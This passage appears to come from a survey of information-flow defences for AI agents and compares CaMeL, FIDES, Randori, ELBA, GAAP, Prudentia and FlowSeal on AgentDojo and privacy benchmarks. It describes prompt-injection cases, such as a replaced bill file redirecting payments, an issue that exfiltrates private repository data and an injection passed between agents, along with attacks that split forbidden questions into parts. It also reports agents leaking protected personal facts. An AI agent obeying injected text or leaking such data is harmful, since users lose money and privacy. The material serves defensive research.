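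In LLMbda, a program can also set up its own quarantined model. The command `fork` runs part of a program on a temporary copy of the conversation, and `clear` empties a conversation. Together, they let a model read an email in a fresh conversation and return only a value. Willison, CaMeL and FIDES build the separation into the architecture, whereas an LLMbda program can add it case by case.

### Where the tracking stops

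Garby and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL's label tracking, besides Fenton's leak and the untracked retry loop. CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. A program could do this by accident while composing an ordinary sentence.

These are faults in one implementation, and someone could repair them individually. But CaMeL has no formal definition of its rules apart from its interpreter's Python code, so it is hard to know when the list is complete. According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper calls formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. The paper also acknowledges the problem with retries, and CaMeL censors error messages to reduce what a failed attempt can reveal, though without a formal guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a small language designed for security,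 because the restricted Python keeps exceptions, which can change a program's course at almost any line, and types that the interpreter knows only when the program runs.

Garby and colleagues also had trouble with retries when they wrote an agent in LLMbda, where label tracking covers the loop that repairs faulty programs. Suppose the model's first program reads a web page and then stops because of a programming error. The error message may depend on the page, so the conversation and the next program both become untrusted. The next program is therefore not allowed to send money, even if the error was only a misspelt name.

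Their agent, Randori, avoids this by having the model write a program and test it in an artificial environment, where the tools' responses contain nothing from the outside world and can count as trusted. The model corrects the program as often as necessary before the agent runs it on real data. Making the corrections before the real run also prevents the agent from repeating real actions, such as a payment that went through before a later line failed.

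The artificial practice environment raises no information-flow errors, so a program may work there but be blocked when it meets real, untrusted data. Some jobs also need untrusted data in a sensitive place, such as finding a friend's bank details on his website and sending him $50. For these cases, Randori lets the model write endorsements into its program. The model writes them before it has seen any outside data, so text on a web page can't cause it to add one. The model could still endorse too much. And if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, an attacker who replaces the file gets paid, because the program endorses whatever the file contains.

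### Letting a compiler check the generated program

Another way to avoid a new and possibly faulty interpreter is to have the model write in an established language whose compiler can enforce the policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this in Haskell, where a program's type shows what effects it may have on the outside world. Its system, ELBA, gives the model a task, a list of available functions and a required type. ELBA compiles the model's program and runs it only if it has the required type. Otherwise it returns the compiler's error message to the model, which tries again.

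Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The developer supplies two functions, written here in simplified form:

```
dblpFetchBib    : paper identifier → Trusted Bib
appendToBibFile : Trusted Bib → BibIO
```

The agent's program can sort and filter entries, but it can create a `Trusted Bib` only by fetching one from DBLP. It also can't bypass `appendToBibFile` with Haskell's general file-writing function, because the program's required type allows only the effects in `BibIO`, so a program with an invented entry doesn't compile. An agent with a fixed set of tools could enforce the same rule by combining fetching and writing in one tool, but the model would then have to look through the entries one by one instead of writing code to sort them.

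Generated programs can also call the model again. An agent might search DBLP, look at the first result and pass it to a second agent that decides whether to refine the search. The compiler requires the type of the second agent's program to fit within the type of the first's, so the second agent has the same permissions or fewer. Calling the model again restores the usual cycle of acting and observing, which CaMeL largely gives up by planning in advance.

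Zhou and colleagues control information flow with LIO, the Haskell library that keeps one current label for a whole computation. Its function `toLabeled` runs part of a program separately and returns a sealed result without raising the label of the rest. An outer agent can have an inner agent read untrusted messages and draft a reply, and can pass the sealed draft to a tool that checks its label and sends it. This reproduces Willison's pattern, except that the inner agent may keep its tools. LIO checks each call against the inner agent's current label, so after reading a stranger's message, the inner agent can still use any tool that the policy allows in that state.

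The compiler ensures that the program uses only LIO's operations, and LIO checks the labels as the program runs. The guarantee also covers code that the developer wrote around the agent, including the retry logic, as long as it is all in the same language. An untracked loop like the one around CaMeL's interpreter would have to be outside the Haskell program.

Odersky and colleagues' system, TACIT, relies more on checking code before it runs. It uses Scala, whose types can record which capabilities a piece of code holds. Garby and colleagues say the compiler uses this record to stop generated code from sending classified data through an unauthorised effect, such as a network connection. As in Hardy's answer to the confused deputy, code can use a resource only if somebody has given it a capability for it.

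Both typed systems let a model read untrusted data and then write more code. Garby and colleagues point out that security therefore depends entirely on the type rules. When a model writes its program before reading anything, many attacks fail because the program contains no call they could misuse. For instance, a request to summarise recent payments leads to a program that never sends money. An agent that continues writing code after reading the payments might be led to add such a call, and then only the policy prevents the call from running.

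### Private data when the request itself may be hostile

All the designs described so far trust the user's request. As Willison warned, that assumption fails if the user pastes in text from a website. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that trusts neither the prompt nor the model but protects only confidentiality. An attacker may steer the agent but can't use it to send private data to anyone the user hasn't approved.

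GAAP keeps items such as the user's date of birth and passport number in a private store. Each item's name also serves as its label, and GAAP adds an item only after the user confirms it, so the agent can't label a passport number as something harmless. The user refers to items by name in her requests. For example, she asks whether she can vote given her age, without stating that she is 20. The agent writes a program that fetches the item, and GAAP tracks the item's label through the program.

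Before a tool call, GAAP works out who would receive each argument. This depends on the tool, since saving a file online reveals it to the storage company, while an email reveals its contents to the mail provider and the recipient. GAAP gets these facts from annotations that it expects volunteers to write and the public to inspect. It then allows the call if, for every private item d in the arguments and every party p that would receive it,

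(d, p) is in the user's list of permissions.

If a pair is missing, GAAP asks the user and saves her answer. The list works like an access matrix that fills up as she uses the assistant. It applies to every later task, so if she lets the agent give an airline her passport number for one flight, the agent can give it to that airline again without asking. She can change her permissions, but she has to remember to do it.

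Private data can also come back to the agent from outside. Suppose the agent checks the user in for a flight, and the next day she asks it to email the confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain her passport number, but it arrives from the airline as an ordinary document. GAAP keeps a log of which items it has disclosed to which parties, and it labels anything that comes back from the airline with every item the airline has received. It therefore checks whether the friend may have the passport number. This catches a leak that a system with labels for a single task would miss, but it also spreads labels across tasks. If the airline has received ten private items, every document it returns gets all ten labels, even if the document contains none of those items.

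The same problem affects integrity when an agent keeps notes between requests. *SPA* applies checks on written plans, similar to those in CaMeL, to agents that persist across requests. Suppose that on Monday the assistant reads a stranger's message and saves a note that the accountant has a new address. On Friday the user asks it to send the accounts. The new conversation starts out trusted, and if the note has lost its label, the address will count as trusted too. The stranger's message would then determine where the accounts go, even though it is no longer in the context. The agent's memory therefore has to store the label U with the note, and the monitor has to apply it when Friday's program reads the address.

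## How much security do these agents gain, and how much usefulness do they lose?

Researchers have tested most of these agents on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a bank account, a travel-booking service and a Slack chat. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now more than 900 pairs. In one, the user wants the agent to send her team lead a summary of her unread emails, and the attacker wants it to send her calendar to an outside server. The attacker's instruction appears in realistic content, such as the body of an email.

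After each run, ordinary code scores the agent by checking the simulated world and the agent's tool calls to see whether, for example, money has moved. Utility is the share of user tasks completed, and the attack success rate is the share of the attacker's goals achieved. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its attacks are relatively simple. The benchmark also has no labels, because its designers did not have information-flow control in mind.

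### The first results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues therefore had to add labels and policies before they could test FIDES in 2025. They labelled a field, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. As a result, the test included no attacks through fields wrongly marked as trusted, though such attacks can easily happen in real use. For most consequential tools, such as those that send money, their policy required a trusted call but allowed untrusted arguments. The agent could send a message if the call was trusted, or if every recipient was entitled to read the message and it contained no untrusted links.

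The attacker in these tests knows which tools the agent has and writes instructions for them. The table shows results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The basic agent is the plain agent loop. Injections are totals across the four settings, and the other figures are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
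| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The reports of zero successful attacks depend on what counts as an injection. AgentDojo's scoring still counted a few attacks as successful under policy checks, and Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand. Some were scoring errors, such as counting an invitation that the monitor had blocked. In others, the attacker achieved a goal that the policy did not forbid. One attack made the agent repeat the attacker's recommendation of a hotel, which changed no tool call and revealed no secret but could still lead the user to book that hotel.

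Policy checks lower FIDES's score much less than the basic agent's, whose conversation becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads anything from outside. In banking, checks cut the basic agent's score from 98.8% to 37.5%, and FIDES's from 65% to 52.5%. But switching from the basic agent without checks to FIDES with them still lowers the score from 98.8% to 52.5%.

Some of that loss came from the model and some from the policy. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's completion rate under checks rose from 41% to 68% on travel tasks, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. On banking tasks, it rose only to 56.2%. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning the agent must read untrusted data before it can choose its next call. Their policy generally blocks such tasks, so they expected even a perfect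 model to complete at most about 56% of the banking tasks.

The match is not exact, because agents sometimes complete such tasks by guessing. In one banking task, the user asks for a new password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's untrusted description. The task counted as completed, and the agent broke no rules.

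### Planning first or checking labels?

In the table above, FIDES without checks allowed 21 injections instead of 152 because it kept most untrusted text away from the planner. An agent's design can therefore stop many attacks even without checking labels. Garby and colleagues measured this more directly in a July 2026 study comparing their agent Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

They ran each of 16 user tasks three times without attacks, making 48 runs. They also paired every task with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times, making 432 attacked runs per model. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals in the last column are smaller.

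| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, of 48 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 (75% ± 18.9) | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 (75% ± 20.0) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 (64.6% ± 22.0) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 (62.5% ± 24.2) | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 (54.2% ± 23.3) | 432 of 432 |
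| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 (66.7% ± 23.4) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 (70.8% ± 21.4) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 (37.5% ± 26.6) | 357 of 357 |

Repeated runs of one task tend to end the same way, so Garby and colleagues count 16 observations rather than 48, which makes the 95% confidence intervals wide. The gap between Randori's 36 and unchecked CaMeL's 32 could easily be chance. The gap between 36 and 18 is harder to dismiss as chance, especially since a similar gap appears with MiMo-v2.5.

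Endorsement accounts for part of Randori's lead over the checked version of CaMeL. Without endorsement, Randori completed five or six fewer runs, though still more than 18. The rest of the gap may come as much from differences in the two systems' policies as from differences in their design.

Garby and colleagues then sorted the 144 pairs by whether the attack had any chance against an agent that writes its program before reading. In 97 pairs it had almost none, because the program would contain no call that the attack could use. In the other 47, the program already contains such a call, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that planning first does not necessarily protect the data in it.

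Planning before reading could therefore account for about two-thirds of a perfect security score in banking, without any labels. Even in the remaining pairs, there were few successful attacks left for the labels to prevent. Across the whole table, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded against CaMeL without policy checks and none of 588 succeeded with them, but the checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Judged by these attacks alone, the checks would not be worth the loss in completed tasks.

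A perfect score also leaves uncertainty about how often an agent resists attacks. Randori with MiMo-v2.5 resisted the attack in all 141 attacked runs on the 47 harder pairs, but because there are so few different pairs, the 95% interval for its true resistance rate runs from 92.4% to 100%.

### Assuming that the attack persuades the model

An agent that keeps writing code after reading untrusted data gets no help from planning first, so it is a better test of what policies contribute. ELBA, the Haskell system by Zhou and colleagues, works this way. They compared it with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks, giving each system one attempt per task and using Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4.

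| Model | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

Garby and colleagues cite an earlier result for the Haskell system, then called TypeGuard, which completed 15 tasks with the policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. These newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o, yet they still complete between six and twelve fewer of the 21 tasks when the policies are on. Garby and colleagues quote Zhou and colleagues' explanation that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

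With 21 tasks, a difference of one or two completions means little, but ELBA also led CaMeL with policies on in the attacked runs, where each system had 105 pairs. ELBA took about three times as long in total.

None of AgentDojo's ordinary attacks succeeded against either system, with or without policies. The models apparently did not follow the injected instructions, so these attacks did not test the policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated an attack that always overrides the model's task. ELBA reads data by calling the model again with a task and some input. Whenever the input contained an injection, they deleted the task, so that the attacker's instruction was the only instruction in the prompt.

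Zhou and colleagues ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model. Without policies, 42% of the attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 and about 16% against GPT 5.4. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks on the four models succeeded. AgentDojo's scoring counted 29 of those attacks as successes because the agent visited a certain web address, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found that the visits had carried no private data. Under these attacks, the models completed between 67% and 76% of tasks without policies and between 40% and 48% with them.

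This experiment is much stronger evidence for policies than the ordinary scores are, because a model that ignores today's attacks may obey a better attack. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that attackers who adapt have succeeded every time against a combination of two defences that rely on training the model.

However, an adaptive attacker could also look for mistakes in the labels or for places where the tracking stops, and none of these evaluations tested this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case where the tracking stops between agents. One CaMeL agent reads a database that contains an injected instruction and reports to a second, which coordinates the work. Both treat the instruction as untrusted data. But the planner of a third agent, which handles email, then reads the instruction directly and sends private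 information to the attacker. AgentDojo's single-agent tasks would not reveal this problem.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Attacks on Randori with endorsement succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2 and the same pair of user task and attack. In that pair, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request.

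The attack and the job she wanted done have the same labels, because in both cases an untrusted file determines where the money goes. A policy can forbid that, as Randori without endorsement did, but then the agent cannot pay the genuine bill either. The same kind of task explains many of FIDES's failures in banking. A policy that allows agents to follow instructions in untrusted documents therefore lets some attacks succeed, while one that forbids it makes the agents less useful.

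Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was this case, which CaMeL's developers had excluded from the attacks they meant to stop. In the other, an agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and repeated the attacker's sentence. The same kind of quoting accounts for the only successful injection in 1,926 trials against TACIT, the Scala system. Garby and colleagues reasonably take this as a limit of information-flow defences in general, since independently built systems failed on the same few cases.

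More detailed labels could narrow the problem. If the file recorded a verified author, a policy could let the electricity company's bill authorise a payment only to that company. The policy would not detect an inflated amount on a genuine bill, so somebody would still have to check the payment.

### Counting how often the agent has to ask

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to agents with labels. It requires these agents to finish without help and counts every refused call as a failure, while the unprotected agent may make any call. Many real products instead have the user approve some calls. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for example, asks for approval of any tool call that does more than read. A fairer comparison would count the approvals each agent needs.

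They define TCR@k as the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* requests to a person. Their agent, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. The model can see the labels and policies, so it can avoid plans that the monitor would block. The model must explain why it needs a hidden variable before reading it. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each later call. For example, if a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the list once instead of approving ten calls.

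With GPT-5, the AgentDojo results were:

| Agent | Completed with no requests | With at most one | With no limit | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed as many tasks without asking for approval as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. This is the best evidence so far that strict policies need not make an agent much less useful, but the result depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

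No people took part in the experiment. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every malicious one, although they share Willison's worry that people stop reading such requests. Fewer requests should help. But an endorsement is a bigger decision than an approval, because if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email with ten jobs, the agent will treat it as trusted and the monitor will no longer flag the calls that follow from it.

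They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser, using simulated copies of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. It completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent, because the injected text never reached its planner and so could not confuse it. However, WASP suits this design very well because its two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the agent to know what other people have written.

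The extra planning makes tasks more expensive. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The average number of turns was 2.9, 4.5 and 6.2, respectively. Kolluri and colleagues did not try to reduce these costs, but they suggest that training a model on the policies would shorten both the prompts and the planning.

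### Use in products

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post by the group behind FIDES and Prudentia, says the company has begun to use labels in its products. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the whole conversation and checks it before tool calls. The setting covers only selected tools for working with GitHub. Microsoft has also added a security module to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. The module can hide untrusted text in variables and pass it to a quarantined model. The post gives no figures on how many people use these features or how often the checks interrupt them.

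One of its examples is an attack demonstrated on programming assistants. A stranger opens an issue (a public request or bug report) that asks for information from a private code repository. An assistant with access to both reads the issue, finds the information and posts it as a public comment. With labels, reading the issue marks the conversation as untrusted, and reading the repository marks it as private. The policy forbids a conversation with both labels from posting in public. An assistant that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can continue without asking for permission.

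Programs from different companies have to be able to pass the labels to one another. Microsoft puts them in spare fields of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so that software that doesn't support the labels can ignore them. GitHub's server can now label its results, marking files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. This rule is simple to apply, but a private repository can contain text that somebody copied from a stranger, which would be wrongly labeled as trusted.

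Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for services that don't supply them. Somebody must first describe the structure of each tool's results, write a function that works out their labels, and choose or write a policy. This is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools, and every mistake weakens the guarantee. Microsoft suggests an easier alternative that relies on the short descriptions many tools already have. It would label everything from tools that reach the outside world as untrusted, and everything that requires a login as private. These defaults are safe if the descriptions are accurate, but an assistant that reads one web page and one document behind a login would need permission for almost anything it sends.

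## Can a policy govern what a text reveals?

An information-flow label records where a text came from, but people usually want to protect a fact, whichever text it appears in. Suppose the assistant reads the salary file and writes a note about the budget for the user's whole team. The note contains no figures, but it says that pay is in line with last year, except that Nadia's post now costs more than her manager's. Anyone who knows that the manager used to be the best-paid person on the team can infer that Nadia now earns the most.

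The note gets the label H because the model had the salary file in its context, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor would also block a note saying only that the budget meeting has moved to Friday. Somebody has to declassify either note before it can be sent, and they can't use the label to decide, since both notes have the same one. Labels can also allow too much. If a colleague mentions Nadia's pay rise in a message that the system labels public, the assistant is allowed to repeat it to anyone.

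### When permitted answers combine

Database designers face a related difficulty called the inference problem, in which someone combines permitted answers to work out a forbidden one. Suppose a company lets its staff ask for the average salary of any group of at least four people. Nadia's team has five members, and all but Nadia work in London. An employee can ask for the average salary of the whole team and of its London members, then calculate Nadia's salary from the two answers.

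| Group | Average salary | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole team | 70,000 | 5 × 70,000 = 350,000 |
| Team members in London | 60,000 | 4 × 60,000 = 240,000 |

The difference between the totals is Nadia's salary, 110,000. Both answers comply with the rule, and neither mentions her. The system could refuse the second question after answering the first, but it would have to keep a record of the answers it had given to everyone who might share them. It also can't track what people have learned elsewhere. If the four Londoners told each other their salaries, they could work out Nadia's from the team average alone.

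*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early attempts to anonymise data failed in a similar way. Removing names did not protect people whose other attributes formed a unique combination, especially when an attacker had a second source of information. Differential privacy addresses this by adding controlled noise, so that no single person's data affects an answer much. If the company added a random error of up to 1,000 to each average, the two totals could be wrong by up to 5,000 and 4,000, and subtracting them could give anything from 101,000 to 119,000. It is much harder to add a little noise to a sentence about whose post costs more.

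### Checking words and checking meaning

A program can reliably check whether a note contains the string "110,000". If it used that check to stop notes that reveal a salary of 110,000, it would miss "eleven times ten thousand" and "more than her manager", and it would stop a harmless note about a printer budget of 110,000. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. Whether a text reveals a salary is a semantic question, and the answer can depend on what the reader already knows.

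For texts that are programs, the difficulty is an old one. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind, unless the rule permits all behaviours or none. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They therefore prove a second result, for outputs of limited length, with three assumptions:

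- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when someone instructs it to.
- The reader may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter doesn't know which transformation the reader has in mind.
- If a text is forbidden, a transformed version of it is also forbidden for a reader who can recover the original.

Suppose a filter forbids "Nadia earns the most" and permits "Lunch is at noon". One reversible transformation swaps these two sentences and leaves every other text alone. If the model has applied this transformation and the reader knows it, the reader can infer from "Lunch is at noon" that Nadia earns the most. The filter can't rule out this case, so it must forbid the sentence about lunch too. The same argument applies to every other permitted sentence. A filter that satisfies the assumptions must therefore permit everything or nothing.

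### Does the result apply to practical filters?

The proof requires someone to give the model the code and someone who can decode the output to receive it. A colleague who can both instruct the assistant and read its replies may meet both conditions. In the budget note, though, the assistant included too much by accident, and nobody had agreed on a code. The theorem is little help in predicting how often a filter would catch such accidents. It is also less relevant if the agent's design keeps outsiders' instructions away from the model that writes the reply.

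Glukhov and colleagues give further limits. A model may make mistakes when applying a complicated transformation, although a code interpreter makes them less likely. The strict result also doesn't cover filters that examine the input and output together, because they might see the instruction to use a code. The theorem concerns filters that must never be wrong, but a filter that misses a few leaks can still be useful.

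Combining permitted outputs is a more practical threat, and it affects syntactic rules as well. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, a filter permits only two replies. An attacker asks for one bit of the secret in each of several separate conversations, telling the model to give one reply for 0 and the other for 1. Eighteen replies would reveal a salary below 200,000, even if each reply looks harmless. A designer can prevent this by approving a small set of inputs and outputs and checking every combination in advance, but the model then becomes little more than a lookup table.

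### Limiting what answers reveal

In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues stop classifying each answer as permitted or forbidden and measure how far the answers move a reader towards a forbidden conclusion. If *p* is the reader's belief in the conclusion beforehand and *p′* the belief afterwards, the leakage is

p′ log (p′ / p).

Suppose a colleague initially thinks each of the five team members is equally likely to earn the most, so *p* is 0.2 for Nadia. If the budget note raises this to 0.8, the leakage is 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6 bits. Unlike the leakage measures for password checkers, this one counts only shifts in belief towards conclusions that the policy forbids.

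The measure can cover many answers, which matters because attackers can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. Glukhov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model broke each question into parts, sent them to a larger model protected by filters, and combined the replies. With one attacking model, leakage on the biology questions averaged 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard method of tricking the larger model into answering directly. The split questions also triggered the filters less often.

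Their proposed defence sets a limit ε on the expected leakage from one answer, for any reader and any question the designer has allowed for. The system then gives its real answer with probability

t = ε / (leakage in the worst case),

or always, if that ratio is above 1. Otherwise it returns something safe, such as an empty reply. If the worst answer settles who earns the most for the colleague above, it leaks log 5, or about 2.3 bits. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the system would answer only about 4% of the time.

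Wherever the system applies this mechanism, its usefulness falls in the same proportion, to about 4% of what it was. Still, twenty answers could leak 20 × 0.1 = 2 bits in total, and more if the answers depend on each other in certain ways. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, roughly, under any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε, honest users can learn a lot about subjects far from the forbidden ones but little about subjects close to them. The assistant could discuss lunch freely but give a manager little help with a legitimate question about pay. The designer would also have to estimate what each reader believes, which is rarely practical in an office.

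### Contextual integrity

All of these methods assume that somebody has decided which facts to forbid. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that this depends on the setting, because each setting has its own norms about who may pass on what. Her theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition under which the sender passes it on. The same fact, Nadia's salary, can flow in different ways:

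| Sender | Recipient | Condition | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll office | tax authority | the law requires it | yes |
| Payroll office | a colleague | none | no |
| Nadia | a colleague | she chooses to | yes |

A set of permitted readers on the salary file would exclude the colleague but would not account for why Nadia may tell him. GAAP's permissions also pair an item with a recipient and leave out the rest of the setting. The theory also covers information that has no secret label. Nissenbaum argues that surveillance in public can violate privacy, even though anyone could have seen each event.

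Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into a logic. Their norms can be positive, for actions that are allowed, or negative, for actions that are not. Norms can also refer to the past and the future, for example by requiring that a person agreed beforehand or that the sender does something afterwards. According to Barth and colleagues, the logic can express many rules from American privacy laws, including HIPAA, which covers health records. A positive norm for the salary file might look like this, in simplified notation:

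```
payroll officer p may send message m to r if
    m contains q's salary
    and r is q's manager
    and p has previously notified q
```

Ordinary code can check the last two conditions against company records, but checking the first requires understanding the message. The logic makes the policy exact, but it doesn't determine whether the budget note "contains" Nadia's salary.

### How well do models follow the norms?

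A language model can attempt that judgement, but models have often done worse in practice than their answers to questions suggest. *PrivacyLens*, a 2024 benchmark, found that models behaved differently as agents than when answering questions about privacy, and that leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions, according to *IDP-Bench* (2026). *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to close this gap by training models to apply the norms themselves.

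*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) ran a much larger test, giving 936 office tasks to 12 agents that combined eight models with four frameworks (the software that runs the agent loop). In one task, someone in a personnel department asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a sensitive background check and includes it in a message to the hiring manager, who did not need it.

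For each task, a written contract lists protected facts and the people who must not receive them. Guo and colleagues had a model play three people, ranging from very strict to relaxed about privacy, and kept a fact on the list only if the model judged its disclosure inappropriate in all three roles. They also checked each contract against the text of a privacy law or regulation. The instructions never contain a request for a protected fact, but they may encourage the agent to include one, for instance through a request for a self-contained briefing. The table shows five of the agents. A run counts as a leak if at least one protected fact reaches someone who must not receive it.

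| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

An agent could clearly be good at the task and still leak private information. The framework mattered too, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 84.7% of personal preferences. They seem to protect information that looks secret in any setting better than information that is private only in certain settings. *Capable but Careless* (2026) similarly attributes leaks by computer-use agents to their including more information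 than the task requires.

These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked information. They also did not show the agents the contracts or the laws. The experiment measures how well agents guess unstated norms under difficult conditions, and an agent with written rules might do better. A model judged whether information had leaked, but human checks mostly agreed with it.

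### Taking the decision away from the model

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues conclude in *Privacy Conductor* (2026) that a model should not decide who may receive a document. In their design, a gate made of ordinary code checks each request before the model sees the document. The gate uses the requester's role, the document's label, and a list of the people each requester is responsible for. A doctor can therefore read her own patients' records but not everyone's. The wording of the request does not affect the decision, and the same request always gets the same answer.

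The test of the gate used an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which gives 2,520 possible requests. When a person wrote the labels, the gate's decisions matched the policy on every request. Six models then wrote the labels, one of them in two settings. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. As a result, the gate wrongly granted 9 to 64 requests and wrongly refused 26 to 100, depending on the model.

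When each model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions changed. Majority voting did not reliably help. In a separate test on 214 disclosures from court cases about HIPAA, the most accurate model agreed with the courts 87.8% of the time but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. The changes between repeated runs don't depend on that person's judgement, so they are stronger evidence. Thornton and colleagues explain the weak results on permitted roles by noting that a document's contents don't determine who should receive it, so somebody with authority has to decide. Their gate, however, treats each document as a whole and controls only what reaches the model. If the user may read the salary file, the gate passes it to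 her assistant but does not control what the assistant then writes to her team.

### FlowSeal

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, check that outgoing text. Their system, FlowSeal, begins with records that already carry labels for who owns them and who may receive them. It tracks which of these the agent has read and intercepts every call that would write or share something. Content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

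label(c) ⊑ label(d), or checker(c, d) = SAFE.

The checker is a separate model call that receives the protected records and the proposed text, but none of the conversation in which someone may have misled the agent. It must block any text that reveals, confirms, denies, paraphrases or summarises a protected record, so it should stop the budget note and both salary averages. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake, but the proof does not establish whether the checker can correctly judge what a text reveals.

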